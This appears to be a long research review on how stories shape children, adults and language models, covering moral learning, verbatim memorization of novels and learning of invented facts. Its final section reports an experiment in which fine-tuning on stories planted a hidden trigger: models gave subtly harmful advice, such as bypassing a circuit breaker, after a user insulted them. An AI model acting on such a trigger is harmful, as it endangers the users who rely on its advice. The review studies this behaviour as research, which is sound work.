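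The English children were poorer and more rural than Larsen's, and they had to retell the story before the second sharing test. Russell and Cain had told them to listen carefully so that they could do this. The researchers think this instruction may have drawn the children's attention to the events instead of the lesson, and that the retelling may have interrupted any immediate effect. So their result weakens the case for human characters but doesn't settle it.

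Human characters might still help children follow a story. In *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension*, 108 children aged four and five answered questions about a story better when its characters were human than when they were animals with names like "fox", though the children preferred the animals.

### Plot, moral and conduct in the same reader

None of these experiments measured memory for the plot, understanding of the moral and conduct equally well in the same children. Narvaez and colleagues tested plot and moral but not conduct. Lee and colleagues measured conduct, but asked about key plot points only to make sure the children had followed the story. Larsen and colleagues used questions about the story to decide which children to include in their analysis, so they couldn't show whether children who understood the story better also shared more.

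Russell and Cain came closer by counting how often each child mentioned the theme while retelling the story. Of the 171 children with usable recordings, 87% mentioned their story's theme at least once. Russell and Cain had predicted that children who mentioned sharing more often would give away more stickers, but these children were no more generous. Counting mentions is a rough measure of understanding, since a child can repeat the word "selfish" from the book without seeing what the story has to do with stickers.

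In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, Kruse, Faller and Read (2020) also measured retelling and sharing in the same preschoolers. Children retold stories with a sharing moral in more detail than a control story. But according to Russell and Cain's account of this experiment, the sharing theme didn't affect how many stickers the children gave away. Putting a child's name in the book didn't increase sharing either.

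Age is the best-supported influence on whether a child takes the intended moral from a story. The evidence that rewards work better than punishments comes mainly from honesty tests given within minutes of a story, and the evidence that human characters help is weaker still. In both cases the researchers measured conduct, so a story that didn't change how a child behaved might still have taught the child the moral.

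### What fiction does to adults' beliefs

A story can also change what adults believe about the world, even on points that have little to do with its plot. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained information about the real world. Readers later relied on the stories for facts, even when a story contradicted something fairly well known.

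*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) describes an experiment in which warning students about errors in stories did not make them rely on the stories less. A second experiment used simpler stories, written at a sixth-grade level, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, but this didn't help either. A third reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) examined how long a story's effects on readers' beliefs last. Of the 81 participants, mostly students in Cologne, 58 read a 19-page story about a kidnapping that turns out to be staged. Its characters mention 16 claims about the real world, eight true and eight false, such as the false claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 participants read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement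 with statements about these topics on the same day, and the other half two weeks later.

On a nine-point scale, the beliefs of people who had read a false claim were 0.34 points further from the truth than those of the control group. In the group tested two weeks later, the difference was 0.61 points. True claims made no significant difference at either time, perhaps because most readers already believed them. The false claims were incidental remarks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people also absorb a story's moral more deeply with time.

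### Forgetting where a belief came from

Psychologists call an increase of this kind an absolute sleeper effect. Readers know a story is fiction, which gives them a reason to distrust what its characters claim. The usual explanation is that they forget the source faster than the claim, or stop connecting the two, and so remember the claim without the reason to distrust it. For example, a reader might later recall reading that exercise is bad for the heart, but not that a character in a kidnapping story said it, which would be a failure of source monitoring.

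The explanation works only if readers' memory for the source fades while their memory for the content stays fairly stable. As evidence that memory for the source fades, Appel and Richter cite Marsh and colleagues, whose readers could usually identify what had come from the stories soon after reading them, but did so less accurately after a week. Appel and Richter argue that readers remember the content well because they become absorbed in a story and imagine its events vividly. They didn't measure either kind of memory in their own participants, so they couldn't show that those who forgot the source were the ones whose beliefs changed most.

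The increase is also less certain than the title of their paper suggests. Different people took the immediate and delayed tests, and the difference of 0.27 points between the two groups is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The significant result was the growth in the gap between agreement with true and false claims, from 0.34 to 0.76 points, which came partly from a slight rise in agreement with the true claims. The review *Stories in Action* concludes that the effects of stories may grow over a week or two, but it describes this same study as support.

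*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared a story with a non-narrative message such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at later tests, about two months afterwards on average. The difference between these figures was not significant, so the advantage of stories lasted but did not clearly grow. The effects of both kinds of message could have grown at the same rate, but Oschatz and Marker think it more likely that both faded. Stories had no reliable advantage at either time in changing beliefs, which are what Appel and Richter measured. Being absorbed in a story helped to explain its immediate effect but not its later one.

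Research on repeated statements also counts somewhat against the explanation. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that this effect should grow with time if it comes from forgetting where one saw the statement, but when the researchers tested people at intervals from a few minutes to a month, the effect shrank. However, unlike readers of a story, these participants weren't reading something they knew was fiction, so they started with less reason for distrust that they could forget.

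*Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that source monitoring alone can't explain how people keep fact and fiction apart in memory. Appel and Richter suggested testing their own explanation more directly by reminding readers where a claim came from just before asking whether they believe it. If forgetting the source causes the increase in belief, the reminder should remove it. In *Debriefing works*, researchers told about 1,500 people that the news stories they had read were invented. At a later follow-up, the stories' average truthfulness rating had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6. This shows that people can remember a clear correction, but knowing from the start that a story is fiction is a much weaker warning.

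## Novels that language models can recite

Some famous novels are exceptions to the hypothesis that a model loses most of the wording of the stories it trains on. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, where they tested 14 models on 200 books. The weights of these models are public, so researchers can calculate the probability that a model assigns to any text. The same Llama model can reproduce almost nothing of most of the other books.

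### Measuring extraction

The standard exact-continuation test takes a passage of 100 consecutive tokens, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. The model outputs its most probable token at each step, so the result for each passage is either yes or no.

Checking only a model's most probable continuation misses a lot of memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B differs slightly from the book, so the model fails this test. But chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Sampled this way, the model would produce the exact passage about once in seven attempts, and either the exact passage or a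 version within five small edits of it at least 71% of the time.

The probabilistic version of the test measures this chance directly. It multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each of the 50 true tokens:

p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. This is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. To check the threshold, they tested the Llama models on a novel published after the models' training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a probability at least a trillion times below the threshold.

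The 100-token window moved through each book ten text characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its text characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

### Famous and obscure books

The 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues drew half at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of those authors, at three stricter thresholds. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

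| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 10% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

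At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of *Harry Potter* and nearly all of Orwell's *1984*. But it can reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and its coverage is below 2% for most of the 200 books. An average over the collection would therefore hide the few books that the model can reproduce almost in full.

Larger models usually memorize more, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba cover about 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models also tend to memorize more than older ones of the same size. For *Sandman Slim*, size didn't help, and the small Pythia model did slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B at the strictest threshold.

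Fame probably matters because a famous book appears in the training data many times, in copies, excerpts and quotations. There is a hint of this in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions of the novel, and both contain lines that many websites quote.

In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) had already used a simpler test to find a link between a book's fame and how well models remember it. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 English books and 575 French ones. Each passage had one character's name blanked out and contained no other names, and the model had to supply the missing name. People given such passages got none right. GPT-4 averaged 6.8% on the English books, and the open models stayed below 1%. Most books scored close to zero, while *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* had the highest score for nearly every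 model. GPT-4 got 24% right for older classics and almost as many for science fiction and fantasy, but only 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Its score for a book had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the number of Bing results for that book. Results for the French books were similar, with no model's first guess reaching 1% accuracy in any genre.

A correct name is weak evidence of verbatim memory, though. Some of the *Harry Potter* passages contained words like "Quidditch" and "Muggles", so a model that had only read about the series could guess "Harry". Zhang and colleagues also found that online excerpts can raise a book's score even if the full text isn't in the training data. They warn that a model may recognize a book without memorizing its sentences.

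Tests of exact continuation are also less reliable when the answer is short, because a model can sometimes predict a few words it hasn't memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked a model to complete Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some written too late for it to have seen. When it had to supply only ten tokens, it completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%.

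### Wording that is stored but out of reach

A model that can't continue a passage may still have stored much of its wording. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of *Beloved* when given the standard 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same, so the model must have stored far more of the novel than the shorter prompts revealed. But longer prompts didn't help with every book, and the model couldn't reproduce some passages however much of the preceding text it was given.

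*First Principles* looks for even weaker traces by comparing a book from the training data with a later one by the same author. The model has never seen the later book, so the most probable passage in it, excluding quotations from older sources, shows how predictable the author's prose can be without memorization. Any passage in the older book that is more probable than this counts as memorized. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel was extractable verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. Extracting the weakest traces at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

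Some of that 68.5% may not reflect memory for wording. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of about 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens, or an average of roughly 38% per token. A model that had learned the characters and plot from summaries would also predict many of the novel's words better than those of an unfamiliar book. The researchers limited this problem by matching authors and genres, and two of their four pairs of books belonged to the same series. The result also holds up fairly well at a threshold 100,000 times higher, which 55.6% of the novel still passes.

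Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that parts of books, and sometimes nearly whole ones, can also be extracted from production models, the ones companies offer to the public. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned versions of such models reproduced long passages of books when given only summaries. A chatbot that fails to quote a story when asked ordinary questions may therefore still have the wording in its weights.

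### Repetition and near-copies

All of these examples are published books, and the clearest cases are famous ones. A fable that appears once in the training data is a different case. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested the effect of repetition directly, using small models from the Pythia family. They made two copies of a partly trained model and continued training both on the same data, but added some new passages to one copy's data. The other copy showed what the model would have done without those passages.

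In the most favorable case the researchers report for a batch of 128 texts, the larger of two models could reproduce only about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's developers had trained the models with batches of 1,024. The researchers also examined passages that a model could recite although they seemed rare in its training data, and found that most were filled-in templates, slight variants of more common text, or sequences that followed an obvious pattern. They concluded that memorization from a single exposure is probably an illusion.

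A model of that size probably could not recite the miller fable if it had been trained on it only once. Larger models might do better, since in the same experiments larger and better-trained models memorized longer stretches, and the larger model did so after fewer repetitions.

It's also hard to say how often a model has seen a text, because altered copies count as exposure too. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half each model could complete from the first. A model with 1.6 billion weights could complete about 150,000 of them. After they deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data, a newly trained model could still complete about 40% of them.

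The researchers searched the data for a random selection of these sequences and found near-copies of every one, which the deletion had missed because of small differences. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new model could complete only about 1% of the sequences. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced a distinctive passage without similar text or a pattern to work from.

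*First Principles* objects that a near-copy is training data for all practical purposes, so these results don't make extraction unreliable as evidence of memorization. That seems right for novels. Memorization is harder to establish for a machine-written fable, because millions of others may contain nearly the same sentences. A model might finish "He gave her back the coin and got home after dark" without having trained on the miller's story. To tell whether it had, researchers would need to compare the story with similar fables that they had kept out of training.

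### Two traces or one?

Huang and colleagues' work suggests that language models separate wording from meaning less than fuzzy-trace theory says people do. The researchers tested whether a memorized passage is like a recording that the prompt sets off, in which case every word should depend on the prompt. They replaced parts of the model's internal processing of the prompt with the corresponding parts from unrelated text, and checked whether the next word changed. Many words didn't change, and these depended on other words in the passage, as the object of a sentence depends on its verb. Where the prompt did matter, the model mostly relied on its abstract features rather than its individual tokens.

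In another experiment, the researchers transferred internal states from the copy that had memorized a passage to the copy that had never seen it. The second copy could then produce only the next word or two of the passage. In most of these cases, it could do so even when part of the computation used its own weights, which were trained only on other text. It had also predicted about a quarter of the memorized words without any transfer. Huang and colleagues therefore call "verbatim memorization" something of a misnomer. A model seems to store some parts of a passage and fill in the rest with its general knowledge of language. This is a little like what Bartlett's readers did, except that the model can reproduce the passage word for word.

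*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also fits poorly with the idea of separate traces. In fuzzy-trace theory, a cue that shares only the meaning of a text tends to bring back the gist, but summaries brought back the wording in the models the paper studied.

But a model's memory for wording doesn't depend entirely on meaning. Huang and colleagues also trained models on passages whose tokens they had shuffled, and the models memorized parts of these too, though usually less than they did of the originals. No one ran a counterpart to Reyna and Kiernan's test with children, which would check whether a model is better at answering questions about the passages it can recite. So the experiments cast doubt on separate storage of gist and wording in models, but they leave open whether the wording can fade while the gist stays. It is risky to assume that it will, because when Huang and colleagues tried existing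 methods for deleting memorized passages, the methods often left the wording recoverable and made the model worse at predicting other text.

### Familiar stories with new names

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) borrow the terms "verbatim" and "gist" to describe two ways a model might use what it remembers, without claiming that it stores two memory traces. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six existing sets of questions about characters in television series, films and novels. In one task, the model had to work out who was speaking in a television dialogue with the speakers' names removed.

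Jiang and Ferraro first varied the instructions. When they told the models to recall the names directly and not to reason, accuracy hardly changed compared with neutral instructions. When they told the models to rely on relationships, key events and personality traits, accuracy fell by about 10%. They infer that the models were already relying on verbatim memory under the neutral instructions. But people don't always know how they arrive at an answer, and a model may not be able to switch methods on request.

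Their second test changed the text instead, replacing the characters' names with names from another culture, so that Sheldon and Amy from *The Big Bang Theory* became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 78.2% to 32.0%, and the other two models' accuracy fell from about 61% to 32% and 30%. On questions about the personalities of characters in novels, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 lost only four percentage points, though Llama lost 16. Adding the instruction to use relationships and traits usually lowered scores a little further.

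To check that the new names hadn't made the questions harder, Jiang and Ferraro gave some of the questions to three graduate students. The students' accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. So the models' scores on the original questions depended heavily on prior knowledge of the shows and overstate how well the models can work out a character from the dialogue alone.

It's less clear that the missing knowledge was verbatim. The name "Sheldon" can cue a model's memory of particular lines from the script, but also of what Sheldon is like and how he treats his friends, which is gist. Replacing the name makes both harder to recall. The students' results couldn't reveal this problem, since two of the three students had never seen the series and had little knowledge to lose. Jiang and Ferraro also gave the models short descriptions of the characters, which made little difference. That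 somewhat supports their explanation, although a few sentences can't replace everything a model has learned about a famous character. With a well-known show, there is no way to know what a model learned from the script and what it learned from other people's writing about the show.

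## Invented events: learning facts without learning the wording

When researchers make up an event, they can control everything a model reads about it, because nobody else has written about it. For FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent such events, then separately tested models' memory for the wording and the facts.

They also distinguish two kinds of memorization besides verbatim. In factual memorization, a model restates the content of a training text in different words, such as when it answers a question about an event it has read about only in a news article. In stylistic memorization, its output copies the format or favorite phrases of a training text but has different content. Factual memorization of a story corresponds to knowing what happened in it rather than having learned a moral from it.

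### From made-up events to test questions

GPT-4o first wrote 100 seed events, short premises about things that never happened. Each prompt included a year and some random words to keep the events varied, along with an instruction to avoid science fiction. GPT-4o then expanded each seed into an outline that listed people, places, dates and explanations. It used each outline to write 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.

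It also wrote five questions about each document, such as where someone first tested the "Ring of Silence Protocol" (at Lake Ypsilon). The researchers then gave GPT-4o each question without the document and discarded those it got right, since a model could answer them by guessing or from real-world knowledge. They also discarded exact duplicates, which left 3,036 of the original 7,500 questions.

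Kirchenbauer and colleagues then continued training base models from the Llama and Gemma families. About 5% of the samples in each batch were fiction, and the other 95% were ordinary web text. When they tried 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to memorize the wording without learning anything that carried over to other texts. The researchers divided the fiction in four ways:

| Split | Texts used for training | Texts kept for testing |
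|---|---|---|
| **Event** | All documents about two-thirds of the events | All documents about the other third |
| **Document** | Most of the documents about every event | One document in each style about every event |
| **Style** | Documents about every event in four styles | Documents in the fifth style (news or blogs) |
| **Outline** | Outlines of two-thirds of the events | Outlines of the other third |

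### Memorizing an outline without learning much from it

As training went on, the models could complete the last 50 tokens of more and more training documents, but of almost none of the test documents, which they had never seen. The loss on the training documents kept falling toward zero, while the loss on the test documents fell at first and then rose.

While training and test loss are both falling, the model is learning something that also helps it predict documents it hasn't seen. Once the test loss starts to rise, the model is fitting the particular wording of its training documents and getting worse at predicting other texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore focused on the first 500 or so training steps, before the strongest models had memorized the endings of all the documents.

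Training on outlines hardly had this useful early period. The models soon memorized most of the training outlines, but their loss on the other outlines barely improved. The researchers measured factual learning by making the questions multiple choice, with four options each. Scores improved most after training on varied documents about every event and least after training on outlines. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference.

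These models could memorize an outline and still gain little that helped them answer questions about it, even though an outline states the facts more plainly than an article does. But there were only 66 outlines to train on, compared with about 1,000 documents, and the share of fiction in each batch was the same. The models therefore went through the outlines many more times, so the poor result could come from too much repetition as well as from too little variety.

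### Gains on events the model never saw

Training on the documents also improved the models' answers about events that weren't in them. For the event split, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **About events in the training documents** (1,984 questions) | 31.91% | 45.31% |
| **About events left out of training** (1,052 questions) | 30.51% | 43.44% |

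The improvement was 13.4 percentage points for events the model had read about and 12.9 points for events it hadn't. Training on web text alone didn't produce this improvement, so the fictional documents must have caused it. But they can't have worked mainly by teaching the model facts about particular events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mostly general patterns in the documents. The slightly larger gain on events the model had read about might come from individual facts, but they don't consider that proven.

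Weak answer options explain some of this. The wrong options were answers to other questions, and the small model that picked them to match the right answer grammatically often did so badly. One question, about an event left out of training, was who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon". The options were "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern", and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". Llama chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" after. It only had to learn that a "who" question calls for a person's name.

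"Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions. In both groups, more than a quarter of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the model stopped choosing that option. Excluding those cases, the model corrected 21.0% of its wrong answers about trained events and 19.1% of those about the other events. That difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

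This weakens the evidence that the models learned the facts without the wording. Their scores rose before they could recite the documents, but mostly because they had learned what such documents and their questions are like. The outlines still show that a model can learn wording without gaining much usable factual knowledge.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that small models learned general knowledge before specific knowledge. They trained the models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each answer was overall. They then stopped improving for a while, doing as well as anyone could who knew only which cities were common birthplaces and nothing about any individual. After that, they learned which person went with which city. The researchers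 tested each person's facts in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so the models couldn't succeed by reciting memorized sentences and had to have learned the facts apart from their wording.

As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to give overconfident, wrong answers about people who had never appeared in training. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such errors may accompany accurate recall in current language models.

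Something similar could happen with fables. A model trained on thousands of stories about honest tradespeople, but not on the one about the miller, could guess that he returned the coin, and its answer would sound like a memory. If asked about the weather, it might say just as confidently that it was snowing. If asked where it had learned about honesty, it could produce the baker and the ring from the same general knowledge.

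This is an inference from experiments that used news articles and biographies. Neither group of researchers asked a model to recall a fable, and choosing among four options is much easier than composing an episode.

### Retelling instead of repeating

The comparison of outlines with documents does not show whether variety itself helps a model learn. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this while keeping the amount of relevant text the same in each condition. They chose 36 research papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for their models to have seen. A language model retold each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers. A retelling explains the content in a new form and from another angle, while a paraphrase keeps the structure of the original.

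They measured memory for the original in two ways. The first was the probability a model gave to phrases from the original document when they ended a reworded sentence. The second was its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, some about stated facts and others requiring an inference. These results are for a model with seven billion weights, in the version of the experiment closest to ordinary pretraining. A log-probability closer to zero means the model gave the phrases a higher probability.

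| Training text | Log-probability of original phrases | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the material | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and retellings | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained only on retellings learned less of the wording and more of the facts than the model trained on the original. It assigned lower probability to the original phrases, and its accuracy on factual questions was higher, but only by about five percentage points. Retellings gave little benefit to the smallest model Lee and colleagues tested, which had one billion weights.

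Blog posts and textbook chapters worked about as well as the sets of questions and answers, which suggests that those sets didn't simply prepare the models for the test. The retellings also contained the exact answers less often than the originals did, so they probably didn't give the answers away. General knowledge about the subject could still account for some of the gain, as it did in FictionalQA. To measure that, researchers would need to compare these scores with scores on questions about similar documents that the models had never seen in any form.

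In Lee and colleagues' experiments, paraphrases helped mainly when training batches were small. With small batches, repeating the original improved the model's performance for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and got worse. Paraphrases kept it improving for about 40 exposures. With larger batches, which contained more unrelated text, repetition did much less harm and paraphrases lost most of their advantage. This may explain why an earlier experiment with small batches found that paraphrases helped, while another with large batches found that they hurt.

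### Facts that disappear from a model's answers

A model can also learn a fact and later stop giving it in its answers. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with four billion weights 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

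Right after learning a fact from repeated statements, the model could often state it but not apply it. For example, one question was whether a container made of the metal Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer passed lenient grading if it said that the metal melts below −10 °C, but passed strict grading only if it concluded that the container would melt. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores after training on repeated statements, but only three or four points higher after training on varied examples.

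After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues independently chose the type of training for an early fact and for the ten facts after it. The model remembered the early fact much better when the later facts came with varied examples, but the early fact's own training made no clear difference. Repeated statements also changed the model's weights more, and the researchers did not control for this, so smaller weight changes might explain part of the benefit of variety.

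They then looked at facts about which the model got every question wrong. With repeated statements there were 54 such cases, counting each fact separately in each of three training runs. In the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. Training on later facts had therefore not removed all trace of the facts that the model no longer gave in its answers.

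That trace may be less specific than it looks, because the researchers compared each statement only with its own earlier probability. Training on 19 other invented facts in the same format could make any statement of that kind more likely, including one the model never saw. Testing a lure, such as a statement that Zorvathine melts below −40 °C, would help check this. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show the lost facts could be recovered. The model's general abilities suffered too, with its score on an unrelated set of tasks falling from 81.0% to 62.3% even after training on varied examples.

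### Forgetting or loss of access

Other experiments show more directly that a model can retain a fact it can no longer access. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* describes a model whose accuracy on old facts fell from almost 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers retrained it on half of the old data and tested it on the other half, where accuracy recovered. They took this as evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, because otherwise accuracy on the second half should have stayed near zero.

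In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a model regained some forgotten facts without retraining on old data. They trained the model on two groups of invented people whose attributes came from separate lists, so that no one in the first group shared a hometown with anyone in the second. They then trained it only on new people, whose attributes all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned as the model learned about the new people, and then slowly declined.

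The researchers traced the collapse to a shift in the model's internal states. Learning about the new people moved the states for every old fact in the same direction, toward answers from the second list. The differences between the old facts survived, and subtracting the shift removed the collapse, so the model had only lost access to those facts. The later decline came from separate changes to individual facts, and subtracting the shift did not undo it, so the model was gradually losing the facts themselves. In an ordinary pretrained model with one billion weights, Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost recall by removing a single direction from each weight update.

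Models that haven't just learned something new can also lose access to what they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding passage. By this standard, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not reliably recall 25–33% of the facts when asked in other ways without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. A model that can't answer a question about the miller might be able to after reading the fable's opening, much as longer prompts brought back more of *Beloved*.

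### Substitution or free invention

When the model in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment could no longer give an old fact, it often answered with material from a fact it had learned later. This happened in 225 of the 327 wrong answers (68.8%) from the 54 failed cases. The paper's main text attributes this material to the newest fact, but the more detailed account in its appendix includes any later fact.

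These answers were substitutions, in which a model gives something it learned in answer to the wrong question. The hypothesis about stories concerns free invention, in which a model produces something that was never in its training, so this experiment supports it less than the number of wrong answers might suggest. We can't assume the remaining 31.2% of answers were inventions either, since a wrong answer without a later fact might contain an earlier one or a real-world belief.

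Researchers have studied the same distinction with facts in a model's context, where they know exactly what the model has seen. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models long lists that repeatedly assigned new values to each category, such as a musical instrument, then asked for the category's first or latest value. When models got the latest value wrong, 56.1% of their errors were other values from the same category, and only 0.2% were values that weren't in the list. In most of the remaining errors, they gave no value.

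But *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that as the number of updates grows, wrong answers shift from recent values to older ones and eventually include values that were never in the list. Competition between memories may therefore cause substitution at first and invention once it becomes severe. Neither experiment shows that the same happens with stories in a model's weights. If a model is asked about the miller and tells a story about a baker, it may have confused two fables from its training or made up the second one. The answer would look the same either way, so researchers would have to check the training texts to tell which had happened.

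## Stories about people whose traits pass to the Assistant

The experiments with invented events measured what models knew. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, is the closest test so far of whether stories also change how a model behaves. The researchers fine-tuned two large models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on thousands of short stories about people with distinctive habits or attitudes, then checked whether the Assistant showed the same traits in ordinary conversations. It often did, even though the characters were all human and the Assistant kept describing itself as an AI.

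### How the researchers made the stories

In each story, one person asks another for help. A language model first writes only the dialogue, using a prompt that specifies the helper's trait, such as starting to talk about crows as soon as the other person forbids something. With a second prompt, the model adds narration around the finished dialogue, so the researchers can change the narration without changing the dialogue.

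In one story, a woman in a test kitchen asks a colleague how long some lemon-tahini bowls will keep, and tells him not to use a certain dataset. He agrees, then says that crows choose which food to hide partly by how shiny the wrapper is. He keeps answering her questions, and every answer includes another fact about crows.

The researchers then turn each story into a chat example in which a user asks for a story without mentioning the trait, and the Assistant replies with the whole text. So in training the Assistant writes about a helper who keeps bringing up crows, but never brings them up itself while helping someone.

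The habits are arbitrary so that it's easier to tell whether a model learned them from the stories. If a model became more polite after training on stories about polite people, the cause might be the characters or some side effect of fine-tuning. But if a model mentions crows when a user says not to recommend marble tiles, it almost certainly learned that from the stories, because nobody would expect fine-tuning to have that side effect.

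Most of the tests use Bloom, an automated tool in which a second language model plays the user for several turns and a third grades the conversation. These conversations involve new situations and look quite different from the training examples, in which the Assistant wrote a whole story in one turn.

These stories don't have a moral like the miller fable's. The narration doesn't judge the helper, and the stories average 500 to 1,000 words, with no clear plot. The experiments therefore test whether a character's trait passes to the Assistant, which isn't quite the same as testing whether the model learns a story's lesson. A fable about a thief who gets caught, for example, teaches the opposite of what the thief does. None of these experiments uses a story whose point conflicts with how its character behaves.

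### Harmful advice after an insult

The first experiment used three training sets, each with 6,000 stories about one person helping another with everyday matters such as planning a trip. In most of the stories, both characters stay polite and the advice is good. In the "sabotage" stories, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but gives subtly harmful advice from then on. The three sets contained 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories.

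The researchers tested the models on subjects that the stories had avoided, such as insulin doses, mortgages and database problems. GPT-4.1 trained on the set with 100 sabotage stories gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. With rude users, the rate was 0.3% before fine-tuning and 0.9% after training on the harmless stories alone. In one conversation, a fine-tuned model gave safe advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted the model.

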